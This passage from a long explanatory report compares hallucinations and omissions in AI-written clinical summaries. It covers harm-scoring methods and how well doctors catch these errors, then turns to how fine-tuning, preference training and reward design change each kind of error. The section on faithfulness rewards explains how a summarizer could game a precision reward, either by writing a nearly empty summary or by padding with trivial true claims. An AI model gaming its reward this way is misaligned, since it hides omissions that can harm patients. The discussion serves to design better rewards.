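The most promising remedy is to summarize the source in chunks and merge the results. For Llama, this cut the drop at the end from 10.3 points to 2.0 and raised the average score. But when Wan and colleagues did this with GPT-4o, the summaries became less faithful in every collection. The two studies used different models, summary lengths and scoring methods, any of which could explain the different results. Splitting a chart can also separate the entry that records starting warfarin from the one that records stopping it, so each chunk summary should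 keep the dates of its entries for the merging step.

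## Weighing errors by the harm that reaches the patient

Some of the three errors in the worked summary are more dangerous than others. The invented heart scan might lead a doctor to skip a test. Following "Continue warfarin" could cause another bleed, but the conflict with "Warfarin stopped" may prompt the doctor to check. Nothing in the summary would prompt the doctor to check for the missing penicillin allergy.

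The harm from an error depends on how serious its consequences could be and on whether anyone catches it before it affects the patient. Few studies have measured either. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for research on medical summaries, cites a review of 30 studies, only one of which analyzed the risks to patients.

### Major and minor errors in 450 notes

Asgari and colleagues sorted errors by whether they could change a patient's care. They ran 18 experiments on 25 consultations each, changing the prompt or the steps around it. Almost all the consultations were mock primary-care visits. A June 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote nearly all of the 450 notes, which apparently include one set written by clinicians and another that the model revised from deliberately bad drafts.

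Fifty doctors were paid £5 a note to check for errors. Two doctors compared each note with its transcript, looking for sentences in the note that the transcript didn't support and clinically relevant sentences in the transcript that the note left out. A senior clinician settled disagreements. An error was *major* if it could change the diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected, and *minor* otherwise.

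| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 191 | 1,712 |
| Share of sentences | 1.47% of note sentences | 3.45% of transcript sentences |
| Major errors | 84 | 286 |
| Major errors as a share of errors | 44% | 16.7% |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

The "hallucinations" include contradictions. Reviewers classified 82 as fabrications, 56 as negations of something in the transcript, 33 as mixed-up topics and 20 as unsupported claims about causes. In examples from the preprint by Asgari and colleagues, an urgent referral to the emergency department that nobody had mentioned counted as major, while invented advice to rest and keep taking Advil counted as minor. The statement "No other significant symptoms" also counted as major, because the patient had reported tiredness and feeling hot.

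### Whether hallucinations are the greater risk

In the study by Asgari and colleagues, the average note had 3.4 times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. A patient is exposed to every error in the note, so by that measure omissions were the greater risk. The researchers conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to cause harm, because 44% of hallucinations were major. That is correct for a single error picked at random.

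The 16.7% also depends on how many minor omissions the reviewers marked. If they had ignored half of the 1,426 minor ones, the share of major omissions would have risen to 29% without any change in the notes, while the number of major omissions per note would have stayed at 0.64.

The per-note comparison may overstate how common omissions are relative to fabrications. The reviewers counted omissions in transcript sentences, and people often spread one fact over a question, an answer and a clarification. A single missing fact could count several times, while an invented fact usually takes up one sentence of a note. The two kinds of major error would be equally common if each missing fact occupied 3.4 transcript sentences on average. That seems high, but the published counts can't rule it out.

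Major omissions outnumber major hallucinations even without two of the worst prompts. Among the experiments the paper describes in detail, the two with the most account for 108 of the 286 major omissions. The other 400 notes had 178 major omissions and at most 59 major hallucinations, or about three to one.

The best argument for worrying about hallucinations is that they were most common in the plan, which often contains instructions that a colleague or patient will follow directly. Only 10% of the major omissions concerned the plan or explanations to the patient, while 55% concerned the current complaint and 35% the patient's background, including medications and allergies.

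### How the prompt changed both errors

The experiments also show how much the balance between the two errors depends on the prompt. Each row covers 25 notes:

| Experiment | Method | Major hallucinations | Minor hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Structured prompt | 4 | 5 | 24 | 114 |
| 5 | Extract facts, then write the note | 25 | 29 | 47 | 188 |
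| 8 | Structured prompt with detailed style rules | 1 | 7 | 10 | 74 |
| 6 | Fixed data fields, early prompt | 4 in total | – | 61 | 130 |
| 11 | Fixed data fields, revised prompt | 2 | 1 | 0 | 54 |

The prompt in Experiment 3 included a warning that every decision was "life or death". In Experiment 8, the researchers replaced the warning with specific rules that required the model to list each medicine with its dose and frequency, keep quantities, include important negative findings, and always document whether the patient had drug allergies. Major errors of both kinds fell. The allergy rule targets the omission in the worked summary, but the researchers also changed the template, so the comparison doesn't show which edit helped.

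In Experiment 5, the model first broke the transcript into short facts and then wrote the note from them. All four error counts rose so much that the team abandoned the method, probably because the extraction lost context that the model couldn't recover when writing the note. Dou and colleagues had better results extracting facts from court documents, but they gave their models a checklist of what to look for. The failure of one extraction prompt with GPT-4 doesn't show that extraction generally makes summaries worse.

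Experiment 8 had ten major omissions and one major hallucination, while Experiment 11 had no major omissions and two major hallucinations. Whether omissions or hallucinations pose the greater risk therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model. However, the team revised its prompts and measured the results on the same 25 consultations, so some of the improvement may not carry over to new ones. A sample of 25 notes is also too small to show that major omissions had disappeared. If 11% of notes had one, a sample of that size would still contain none about one time in twenty.

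Asgari and colleagues also report that their best prompts produced fewer errors than human note-takers. However, they compare the model's *major* errors with *all* errors in an earlier study, in which clinicians averaged one error and four omissions per note. With minor errors included, Experiment 8 averaged 0.3 hallucinations and 3.4 omissions per note, still lower than the clinicians' averages but much closer to them. In their own test of clinicians' notes, the clinicians had slightly more hallucinations and fewer omissions than the model.

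All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, which sells an AI scribe, and their baseline prompts came from its product. Two of them reviewed all the annotations and scored the severity of the errors. A promotional copy of the paper by Asgari and colleagues advertises the evaluation system as part of every Tortus deployment. The team published its prompts, and its ties to the company don't make the counts wrong. But outside raters would help most with the severity scores, which involve more judgment than the counts.

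### A severity table from medical-device safety

To grade the major errors further, Asgari and colleagues adapted a risk table from the safety assessment of medical devices. It combines how often an error occurs with the worst it could do:

| Likelihood | Minor | Significant | Considerable | Major | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high (over 90% of notes) | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| High (60–90%) | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
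| Medium (10–60%) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Low (1–10%) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Very low (under 1%) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

A *minor* consequence is a brief upset or a small injury to one patient. *Considerable* includes a severe injury to one patient, who should recover, and *major* includes one patient's death or permanent disability. *Catastrophic* means death or permanent disability for several patients. "Major" is therefore much more serious here than in the labels for errors, where a change of treatment is enough.

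The table is useful for deciding what to fix first, but it can give very different risks the same score. A possible death in 5% of notes scores 3, the same as a brief upset in 95%. In a hospital that writes 100,000 notes a year, the first would put 5,000 patients at risk of death. The scores are ranks, so adding or averaging them would make no sense.

Grading one note at a time can also understate the consequences, because a software fault can repeat the same error in many patients' charts. One scribe in the census left out working diagnoses in both of its templates and may have had such a fault. If a template regularly dropped allergies, the error would belong in the "several patients" column.

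### What a mean harm of 0.57 out of 7 hides

A finer scale can distinguish an inconvenience from a death, but averaging its scores can hide the dangerous cases. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams et al.) used such a scale on summaries of 100 randomly chosen emergency visits in San Francisco. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, both now old, summarized one clinician's note per visit. The median note was about 800 words long, and the median GPT-4 summary was 235 words.

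Pairs of emergency-medicine residents checked the summaries. Among GPT-4's summaries, 42% had a fabrication, 47% had an omission and 10% had an inaccuracy, meaning a conflict with the note. A third had no errors. A senior emergency physician then scored the potential harm of each GPT-4 error from 0 (none) to 7 (death), with 1 for distress or inconvenience, 3 for temporary harm and 4 for permanent harm.

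The mean was 0.57, which sounds reassuring. Multiplying the number of errors of each kind by their mean harm gives a more useful picture:

| Kind of error | Errors | Mean harm | Total harm points | Errors scoring 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 | 0.67 | 42.9 | 2 |
| Fabrication | 48 | 0.42 | 20.2 | 1 |
| Inaccuracy | 10 | 0.70 | 7.0 | 0 |

Omissions account for 61% of the points because they were more common and, on average, more harmful than fabrications. Inaccuracies were the most harmful on average but were rare. An earlier study of summaries of medical research, *Evaluating large language models on medical evidence summarization*, also traced potential harm mainly to misinterpretation and missing information.

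Three of the 122 errors scored 4 or more and accounted for a fifth of all the points. In the worst, which scored 6, the summary attributed vertigo to a likely stroke when the patient had a migraine. The other two errors were omissions of the activation of the hospital's stroke team and of a measurement of eye pressure. Three such errors per 100 summaries would mean 1,500 a year in an emergency department that discharges 50,000 patients a year, unless someone caught them. The sample is small, so the true rate could plausibly be from under 1% to over 8%.

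A mean per error can improve when a model gets worse. If GPT-4 had made another 122 harmless errors, its mean would have halved to 0.29, with patients in just as much danger. Total harm per 100 summaries doesn't have this flaw. A hospital should also report the number of errors above a fixed level of harm, such as 4, because neither a mean nor a total shows whether the points come from one possible death or seven inconveniences.

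Some of the fabrications came from the way the researchers prepared the notes. In 15 of the 48, including the false stroke, GPT-4 filled in text that the hospital had removed to protect patients' identities. A real chart wouldn't have those gaps, but it has others. The scribes in the census by Fox and colleagues similarly replaced inaudible words with a name or an allergy.

Another 24 fabrications concerned follow-up care, such as appointments nobody had arranged or advice about when to return. Williams and colleagues note that the instructions were often appropriate. That explains some of the low scores, although a patient could still wait for a specialist's call that never comes.

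### The harm in summaries that doctors write

Harm scores for AI summaries mean little without scores for the clinician-written summaries they would replace. Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries* describes a comparison of summaries from 1,294 hospital stays, half written by GPT-4o mini and half by clinicians. Twelve doctors rated the summaries without knowing which ones AI had written. They would have approved 92% of the AI summaries with no more than minor changes, compared with 70% of the clinicians' summaries.

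The harm ratings in *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* (Yesil, 2026) also favored the AI. Missing or incorrect information received a potential-harm score of 3 or more in 26.2% of the AI summaries and 45.1% of the clinicians'. For requested actions and plans after discharge, the figures were 26.8% and 51.5%.

These percentages can't be compared with the three serious errors in 100 summaries that Williams and colleagues found, because the Imperial raters scored whole summaries, Williams's physician scored single errors, and a 3 may not mean the same thing on both scales. A score for potential harm also shouldn't be read as a probability of injury, since it is hard to believe that nearly half of all discharge summaries injure someone. The comparison within the Imperial study is more informative, because the same blinded doctors rated both groups. But it covers mostly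 short stays, with a median of three days, and longer records lead to more omissions.

AI summaries sometimes do worse than physicians' summaries. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* compared 292 pairs of summaries at a Dutch academic hospital. Eight blinded clinicians found the AI summaries less complete than the physicians' and about equally correct. Both of the clinicians reviewing a summary trusted it for 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and 85.3% of the AI's. Since tools and hospitals differ this much, a buyer needs a baseline from its own clinicians.

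### What doctors catch when they edit a draft

The studies above measure the harm a summary would do if nobody corrected it, but a doctor usually reviews it first. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026), posted on medRxiv in October 2026, reports a randomized trial of this review step. The trial assigned 153 children leaving a pediatric emergency department to have their documents either assembled from standard templates or drafted by an open-weight model. The final analysis covered 117 children, 58 of whom had AI drafts.

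Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts. They removed 18 of 22 unsupported additions (82%) but corrected only 6 of 22 wrongly expanded abbreviations (27%). The numbers are small, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large. Families understood their documents equally well in both groups.

A wrongly expanded abbreviation probably goes unnoticed because it looks like something the chart would contain. "PE", for example, can stand for "physical examination" or "pulmonary embolism", a blood clot in the lung. A doctor who reads "history of pulmonary embolism" has no reason to suspect an abbreviation unless they open the original note. The doctor who saw the patient can catch an invented examination more easily, because they know it never happened. Another doctor, such as one who takes over the patient's care, would not know this.

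Combining the two kinds of error would give an overall catch rate of 55% (24 of 44), which doesn't reflect how often doctors caught either kind. The number of edits is even less informative, because a doctor can rewrite several sentences and leave the dangerous one unchanged. As Yesil suggests, auditors should compare the unedited draft with the final record and count the errors that remain.

None of the 117 final records had a discrepancy that the raters considered seriously consequential, but only 58 of the records began as AI drafts. If 5% of AI-drafted records had a serious discrepancy, a sample of 58 would still contain none about one time in twenty.

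These figures cover errors that are visible in the draft. For omissions, the best available figure comes from the trial of CARE, in which clinicians working without it highlighted 50.4%. A doctor's edits can add missing facts, but they can also remove useful content. JUCM, an urgent-care journal, summarizes a South Korean study in which six emergency physicians edited AI drafts for 50 patients. The edited notes scored 4.23 out of 5 for completeness, above the 4.03 for notes the physicians wrote themselves but below the 4.34 for the untouched drafts. The drop from the untouched drafts is small, and some of the deleted material may not have mattered.

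### What physicians notice in chart summaries

Hospitals often rely on users to report errors. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, studied such reports for a summarizer built into the Epic record system at UC San Diego Health. In August and September 2024, ten physicians tried the tool on recent patient records and left written comments on 147 summaries. Two reviewers then sorted the comments by topic, with an agreement beyond chance of 0.64:

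| Topic of comment | Comments |
|---|---|
| Accurate or relevant summary | 71 |
| Missing information | 46 |
| Technical limits, mainly on the amount of text | 27 |
| Confusing information | 20 |
| Hallucination or wrong information | 5 |

Physicians mentioned missing information about nine times as often as hallucinations. One summary, for example, left out that a patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, although this was in one of its source notes. The few wrong statements could still be dangerous. One summary described the narrowing of a heart valve as moderate when the cardiologist had called it severe, which could lead a doctor to delay treatment.

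The tool used GPT-4 from March 2023 and could handle only 8,192 tokens, including its own output. One physician complained that this had limited a summary to two notes. Newer models can handle far more, so the ratio of nine to one probably applies more to that tool than to current ones. Kahl and colleagues also used the same prompt for emergency and primary-care physicians, who need different facts.

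Physicians can comment only on errors they notice. Those who don't already know the patient may miss an omission, and readers won't notice a plausible fabrication unless they check it. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes a later evaluation of another Epic summarizer, in which an automated detector checked 40,452 claims in 671 summaries and flagged 11.79% of the claims, or about seven per summary. By comparison, physicians at San Diego made five comments about errors in 147 summaries.

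The products and methods differ, so the second tool isn't necessarily less accurate. The detector also made mistakes, disagreeing with physicians on about 3% of the claims in a validation set of only five summaries. If all of those were false alarms, such errors could account for a quarter of the flags. Still, the gap is wide enough that a low number of complaints about fabrications shouldn't be taken as evidence that fabrications are rare. The same caution applies to Stanford's discharge-summary tool. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge Summaries* reports that feedback on the tool described some omissions, rare hallucinations and generally low risk.

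The second Epic tool also read an average of only 5.8% of the available notes. Some of the rest were surely repetitive, but if the penicillin allergy appears only in an unread note, checking the summary against the notes the tool read won't reveal the omission. Many users may not look further, since 45.9% of the clinicians surveyed felt comfortable relying on the output with little verification.

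### Building a harm score

These studies supply the parts of a simple score for each kind of error:

harm score = errors per note × share that could change care × share not caught × severity

The summarizer's total score is the sum of its scores for each kind of error. The first three factors estimate how many errors that change the patient's care remain in the final note, and severity weights those errors by how much harm they could do.

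The example below combines the figures above. **They come from different tools, patients and reviewers, so the results illustrate the method and don't estimate the harm from any real product.** The error counts and the shares that could change care come from Asgari and colleagues, and the severity weights are the means from Williams and colleagues. For fabrications and contradictions, the table uses both catch rates from the pediatric trial because nobody knows which is closer to the rate for the average error of these types. For omissions, it uses the rate for unaided clinicians in the CARE trial.

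| Per 100 notes | Fabrications and contradictions, 82% caught | Fabrications and contradictions, 27% caught | Omissions, 50% caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 42.4 | 42.4 | 380.4 |
| Share that could change care | 44% | 44% | 16.7% |
| Care-changing errors | 18.7 | 18.7 | 63.6 |
| Share not caught | 18% | 73% | 50% |
| Care-changing errors left | 3.4 | 13.6 | 31.5 |
| Severity | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
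| **Harm score** | **1.4** | **9.5** | **21.1** |

The middle column uses the higher severity for inaccuracies because a wrong expansion replaces a fact in the record instead of adding a new one. Omissions score highest either way, but their lead shrinks from fifteenfold to about twofold when reviewers miss most of the false statements. The catch rate therefore affects this comparison more than the severity weights do, and studies of summarizers measure it least often of these factors.

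A twofold lead is not secure, because the two scores would be equal after correction if each missing fact took up 2.2 transcript sentences on average. On the other hand, the clinicians in the CARE trial were looking for omissions with the source in front of them, and a busy doctor would probably catch fewer than half.

A different prompt can reverse the ranking of false statements and omissions. With the counts from Experiment 11, false statements would score between 0.6 and 4.1, and omissions would score 0. But if 11% of notes actually had a major omission, which we can't rule out from such a small sample, omissions would score 3.7. A hospital comparing prompts should calculate such a range for every score, because the most dangerous errors are often too rare to appear in a small test.

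Severity is the weakest part of the example. Williams and colleagues averaged severity over all errors, including the many that scored 0, but the second factor already excludes errors that couldn't affect care. The example therefore discounts harmless errors twice, which makes the scores too low and may distort the comparison. A hospital that collects its own data should average severity only over errors that could change care.

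An evaluation should also check whether reviewers catch severe errors more often than mild ones. If they do, multiplying the average severity of errors by the average rate at which reviewers miss them overstates the harm that gets through. The evaluation can avoid this by following each error from the draft to the final note and adding up the severity of those that remain.

### Who sets the weights

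Calculating a total harm score requires deciding how many inconveniences are as bad as a permanent injury. Williams and colleagues make that decision implicitly by taking a mean on a scale where each step adds one point. By that weighting, omissions accounted for about twice as much potential harm as fabrications.

If each step instead counts three times as much as the one below it, a 1 is worth 1 point, a 2 is worth 3, a 4 is worth 27 and a 6 is worth 243. Fabrications then score higher than omissions, because the false stroke alone is worth more than all 64 omissions combined, which total at most about 159 points. If each step counts only twice as much as the one below it, omissions still score at least as high as fabrications. Whether fabrication or omission is more dangerous in this study therefore depends on the weights and on a single error. An evaluation should fix its weights before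 scoring and report whether other reasonable weights would change the ranking.

Even with fixed weights, people disagree about how to score an error. *Differences in the perception of harm assessment among nurses* tested the original version of the scale that Williams and colleagues adapted. Korean nurses agreed only slightly more than expected by chance, with a kappa of 0.21. They were rating harm in reported incidents, while Williams's physician had to imagine what might happen. Williams's study used only one physician, so it can't show whether a second would have scored the errors the same way.

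Agreement about harm varies in other settings. In *Getting the whole story*, two researchers rated the harm in 101 reports from patient complaints and reached a kappa of 0.63, higher than the nurses' kappa. Part of the difference may come from the measure, because the researchers used a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for ratings that are close but not identical. In *The incidence of avoidable healthcare-associated harm in prisons in England*, family doctors judging whether a case involved avoidable harm reached a kappa of only 0.12, although they agreed 92.9% of the time.

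One cause of disagreement in the prison study was that the family doctors often reported harm where the research team saw poor care that had done no damage. A rubric for summaries also needs to define what counts as harm. For the missing penicillin allergy, it should specify whether to score the worst possible reaction, the most likely one, or only what happened to the patient. A written rubric helped the models that graded omissions for Fox and colleagues, and it would probably help people too.

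Clinicians shouldn't set the weights alone. *Implementation, evaluation, and recommendations for extension of AHRQ Common Formats* (Collins, Couture and colleagues, 2018) compared the US reporting standard that includes the nurses' harm scale with a system in which patients and their families reported safety concerns, and found large gaps in what the standard could record. A physician might give an unarranged appointment a 1 for inconvenience, while a patient who has taken a day off work and traveled to the hospital might rate it higher.

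The doctors who receive the summaries should also help weigh the errors, because they have to act on the summaries without having seen the patient. A hospital could have several of these doctors, along with patients and the staff who write the notes, independently score the same sample of errors. If the ranking of two summarizers depends on whose scores the hospital uses, it should report both rankings, since an average would hide the disagreement.

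## Which training signals reduce which error

A hospital that has decided which errors do the most harm may want to train its summarizer to make fewer of them. Asgari and colleagues showed that rewriting the prompt can remove many errors, but training changes the model itself. Training requires a signal, such as an example to copy or a score to raise, and it can only reduce errors that affect that signal. If a score stays the same when a summary omits the patient's penicillin allergy, training on that score won't teach the model to include the allergy.

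The experiments so far mostly use small or old models, which take little compute to retrain. The direction of an effect is therefore more likely to carry over to current models than its size.

### Imitating human summaries

*Supervised fine-tuning* gives the model a record and trains it to assign a higher probability to each word of a summary that a person wrote. This process doesn't check the summary against the record, which is a problem when the writer used information that wasn't in the model's input.

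Suppose a doctor writes "Heart scan normal" in the 71-year-old woman's summary after seeing the scan on another hospital's system. The scan isn't in her chart, so the model can't learn where the statement came from. It may instead learn that summaries of patients with atrial fibrillation tend to mention a normal heart scan, and then write the same about the next such patient.

Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, checked 100 summaries that doctors at a Boston hospital had written for their patients. They compared each summary with the chart's account of the hospital stay, the only section the model would receive, and found 271 unsupported statements and 15 contradicted ones. Many were probably true, since the doctors could also draw on the rest of the chart and on what they had seen themselves.

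The researchers removed or replaced these statements by hand. They trained one copy of Llama 2 70B on the 100 original summaries and another on the 100 cleaned ones, then had both copies summarize 20 other hospital stays:

| | Trained on original summaries | Trained on cleaned summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported statements | 49 | 27 |
| Contradicted statements | 3 | 4 |
| Key facts missing per summary | 3.77 | 3.73 |
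| Words per summary | 98 | 96 |

Cleaning the examples removed almost half of the fabrications and left omissions unchanged. This makes sense because the researchers removed unsupported facts from the examples but did not systematically add missing ones. There were too few contradictions to compare.

Examples in a prompt may have a similar effect. GPT-4 produced 14 errors in 20 summaries when prompted with five original examples, 8 with five cleaned examples, and 9 with none. The original examples may have been worse than none, although chance could explain the difference between 9 and 14.

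Imitation can increase omissions too. Song, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback*, trained Llama 3 8B on human-written summaries from seven collections, including news, medical articles and meetings. The share of key facts missing from its summaries rose from 41.7% to 50.4%, and the share of unfaithful sentences from 13.6% to 22.6%. Omissions rose even though the key facts came from human-written summaries in the same collections, which should have favored a model trained to write like them.

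### Preference pairs from a hallucination detector

A model can also learn from pairs of summaries in which one is marked as better. Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, produced such pairs without human labels:

1. The model summarizes a record.
2. A detector marks passages of the summary that seem unsupported.
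3. The model receives the record and the marked summary, and revises the summary.
4. The detector checks the revision, and the cycle repeats until it finds nothing more or reaches a fixed limit.
5. The first summary becomes the rejected half of a preference pair, and the revision becomes the preferred half.

The researchers then trained the model on the pairs with *direct preference optimization* (DPO). Fan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Language Models with Clinical Expertise*, write out the objective, which for a single pair is:

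loss = −log σ( β × [ log( p(w) ÷ p₀(w) ) − log( p(l) ÷ p₀(l) ) ] )

Here *w* is the preferred summary and *l* is the rejected one. Given the record, the model being trained assigns them probabilities p(w) and p(l), and a frozen copy from before training assigns them p₀(w) and p₀(l). The function σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from the frozen copy. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs.

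At the start, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both ratios are 1, the difference between their logarithms is 0, and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.693. If training then doubles the probability of the preferred summary and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.626 with β = 0.1, the value Fan and colleagues used.

The formula has no term for fabrication, omission or contradiction. The model learns whatever distinguishes the preferred summaries from the rejected ones. It can learn to leave out invented heart scans when only the rejected summaries contain them, and to include allergies when only the preferred summaries mention them.

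When the preferred and rejected texts in a training pair differ in many ways, nobody can tell which difference the model learned from. Fan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B to rewrite intensive-care nursing notes, using expert-checked GPT notes as the preferred versions. Experts' ratings for accuracy, completeness and logical consistency each rose by about 14 points. The gain in logical consistency is some of the only evidence that training might reduce internal contradictions, but it comes from a general rating of rewritten notes, not a count of contradictions in summaries.

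### Fewer fabrications, but as many contradictions

Seethakantha and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on the task that Hegselmann and colleagues had used, apparently with the same 20 hospital stays. Two clinicians independently marked the errors without knowing which method had produced each summary, and their disagreements went to adjudication. They also rated each summary's relevance from 1 to 5. The error counts below add up the study's nine categories of unsupported statement:

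| Method | Unsupported | Contradicted | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 21 | 8 | 3.23 |
| Imitation of clinicians' summaries | 50 | 7 | 3.03 |
| Preference training, pairs made with MedCat | 7 | 8 | 3.90 |
| Revision at answer time, no detector | 29 | 2 | 4.20 |
| Revision at answer time, MedCat | 24 | 1 | 4.13 |
| Revision at answer time, LLM detector | 17 | 5 | 3.95 |

Preference training cut hallucinations by 48%, from 29 to 15. The whole gain was in fabrications, which fell by two-thirds. Contradictions stayed at eight, more than half of the remaining errors. A hospital that looked only at the total would miss this. On the worked chart, it might get a summarizer that no longer invents heart scans but still writes "continue warfarin".

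Revision at answer time with the same detector had the opposite effect, nearly eliminating contradictions but leaving slightly more unsupported statements than prompting alone.

The detector, MedCat, might explain why preference training did not reduce contradictions. It recognizes medical terms and flags those that appear in the summary but not in the record. It would flag an invented scan but not a contradictory instruction to "continue warfarin", since warfarin is in the record. But this can't be the full explanation, because revisions made with MedCat had only one contradiction. If the training revisions were similar, many preferred summaries should have had contradictions corrected, whether or not MedCat had flagged them.

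A more plausible explanation is that avoiding fabrications and correcting contradictions require different skills. A model can learn a general habit of leaving out doubtful additions, which works on any record. To get the warfarin instruction right, it has to read this patient's chart correctly. Revision gives the model a second look at the chart, and left only two contradictions even without a detector. The trained model writes its summary in one pass. Seethakantha and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they could by having the trained model revise its own summaries.

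The error counts are very small. If errors were independent, chance would produce a split as uneven as 21 to 7 about once in 80 comparisons, and one as uneven as 8 to 1 about once in 26. The evidence is weaker than those odds suggest, because errors in the same summary are not independent and the reported preference-trained model was the best of several versions. The results also don't include summary lengths, and a model can reduce its error count by writing less.

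It is unclear how much the detector contributed to the training. When Hegselmann and colleagues tested MedCat on model-written summaries, only 3.4% of its flags matched a real error, and it found 20.3% of the errors. The revision prompt allowed the model to keep flagged text that was accurate, which may have limited the damage from false alarms. The study did not include a comparison with preference pairs from revisions made without a detector, which would have shown whether the flags helped.

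No one counted omissions either. The revision prompt included an instruction to add clinically important facts missing from the draft, so the pairs could also have taught the model to omit less. The rise in relevance from 3.23 to 3.90 is consistent with this, because Hegselmann and colleagues based their relevance ratings on the number of missing key facts, with a 4 meaning one missing fact. Omissions may therefore have fallen, but these ratings are weaker evidence than checking the summaries against a list of key facts.

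The method also reduced errors unevenly in two smaller models, from 26 to 13 for Llama 3.2 3B but only from 15 to 13 for Gemma 3 4B, according to a single clinician's counts. These counts are not broken down by error type.

### When a faithfulness reward prefers an almost empty summary

*Reinforcement learning* uses scores instead of pairs. The model writes several summaries of one record, a program gives each a score, called the *reward*, and training makes the better ones more likely. *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards* (Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of this method for clinical notes that compares each note's reward with the average for the notes generated from the same record. Training raises the probability of notes above the average and lowers the probability of notes below it, with larger changes for notes further from the average.

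Suppose the group consists of the four versions of the worked summary from the discussion of precision and coverage. The first reward in the table is precision alone. The second is F1, which combines precision and coverage:

F1 = 2 × precision × coverage ÷ (precision + coverage)

| Version of the summary | Precision | Compared with average | F1 | Compared with average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 0.80 | −0.08 | 0.82 | +0.10 |
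| Heart scan deleted | 0.89 | +0.01 | 0.86 | +0.14 |
| Allergy added, heart scan left in | 0.82 | −0.06 | 0.90 | +0.18 |
| Only "Warfarin stopped on 3 March" | 1.00 | +0.12 | 0.29 | −0.43 |

With precision as the reward, training favors the five-word summary most strongly, and even a perfect summary would only tie with it. Training also makes the version with the penicillin allergy less likely, because that version scores below the group's average. With F1 as the reward, the version with the allergy ranks first and the five-word summary scores far below average.

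A summarizer could also get a perfect F1 score of 1 by copying the entire chart. *SUMONE* (2026), which trains a summarizer for the memory of AI agents, addresses this with a length penalty. Another model reconstructs hidden parts of the agent's history from the summary, and a judge scores the reconstruction for precision and recall. The reward then falls in proportion to the summary's length, because otherwise the summarizer could do well by keeping most of the history.

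The same idea works on the chart, which has 59 words. If the reward is F1 minus 0.2 × (words in the summary ÷ 59), a copy of the chart scores 0.80, and a 34-word summary with the allergy added and both false statements removed scores 0.88. Too large a penalty would again favor summaries that leave things out.

A model can also raise its precision by padding its summary with trivial but true claims. Ten more of these would raise the worked summary's precision from 80% to 90%, with both false statements still in it. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a medical consultation model, limits this by weighting claims by importance, so padding barely reduces the penalty for an error in a central claim.

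F1 itself still weights all facts equally and can't register an internal contradiction.

### Training on one quality at a time

Real models trained for faithfulness alone have not collapsed into five-word summaries. Song and colleagues collected summaries from 13 models and had Llama 3 70B score each for faithfulness, completeness and conciseness. They then built preference pairs from one score at a time, or from the average of all three, and trained Llama 3 8B on each set:

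| Pairs chosen for | Unfaithful sentences | Key facts missing | Sentences without a key fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 13.6% | 41.7% | 55.0% |
| Faithfulness | 5.8% | 42.3% | 31.4% |
| Completeness | 15.4% | 36.0% | 56.2% |
| Conciseness | 12.3% | 50.7% | 10.8% |
| All three | 6.9% | 38.6% | 34.1% |

Training for faithfulness cut unfaithful sentences by more than half and hardly affected omissions. This result is less alarming than the worked example, probably because the preferred summaries were ordinary ones by other models and DPO discourages the model from moving far from its starting point. Training on pairs chosen for completeness reduced omissions but slightly increased the number of unfaithful sentences.

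Training only for conciseness reduced coverage more, raising the share of missing facts by nine percentage points. Clinicians often ask for shorter notes, so a company that trains on their feedback could increase omissions without intending to.

Training on all three scores reduced both unfaithful sentences and omissions. The same model chose the pairs and did the scoring in this table, so some of the gain could reflect its biases. However, human annotators found the same pattern on 70 documents, with unfaithful sentences falling from 9.8% to 2.0% and missing key facts from 36.4% to 30.3%.

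The quality of the feedback also mattered. Training on one overall score per summary from Llama 3 8B raised the share of unfaithful sentences to 16.4%, while the same kind of score from the 70B model lowered it to 12.2%. The large reduction came only when the 70B model checked individual sentences and key facts.

In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) had each model write two similar summaries of a news article or Reddit post, and kept the pair only if two automatic measures agreed on which summary was more factual. Training on these pairs raised Llama 3.2 3B's score on a separate factuality measure from 86.1 to 88.7 for news and from 91.4 to 93.5 for Reddit. They also found signs that training for factuality can reduce detail.

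But when GPT-4o mini compared overall quality, it chose the newly trained Llama's summaries over the original model's only 42% to 43% of the time. The reasons it gave suggested that the trained models had dropped details to avoid mistakes. The researchers regard some of these details as unnecessary, which is reasonable for one-sentence summaries. In a patient chart, "facial swelling" might also look unnecessary, but a pharmacist needs it.

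### Rewarding precision and coverage together

The best clinical evidence that one reward can reduce both fabrications and omissions comes from Jhaveri and colleagues at Oracle Health AI. GPT-4o first listed the claims in each doctor–patient conversation. During training, Llama 3.1 8B wrote three notes per conversation, and GPT-4o extracted and checked their claims. The reward was ten times F1. These are the results on new conversations from the training collection and on ACI-Bench, which the model had not seen in training:

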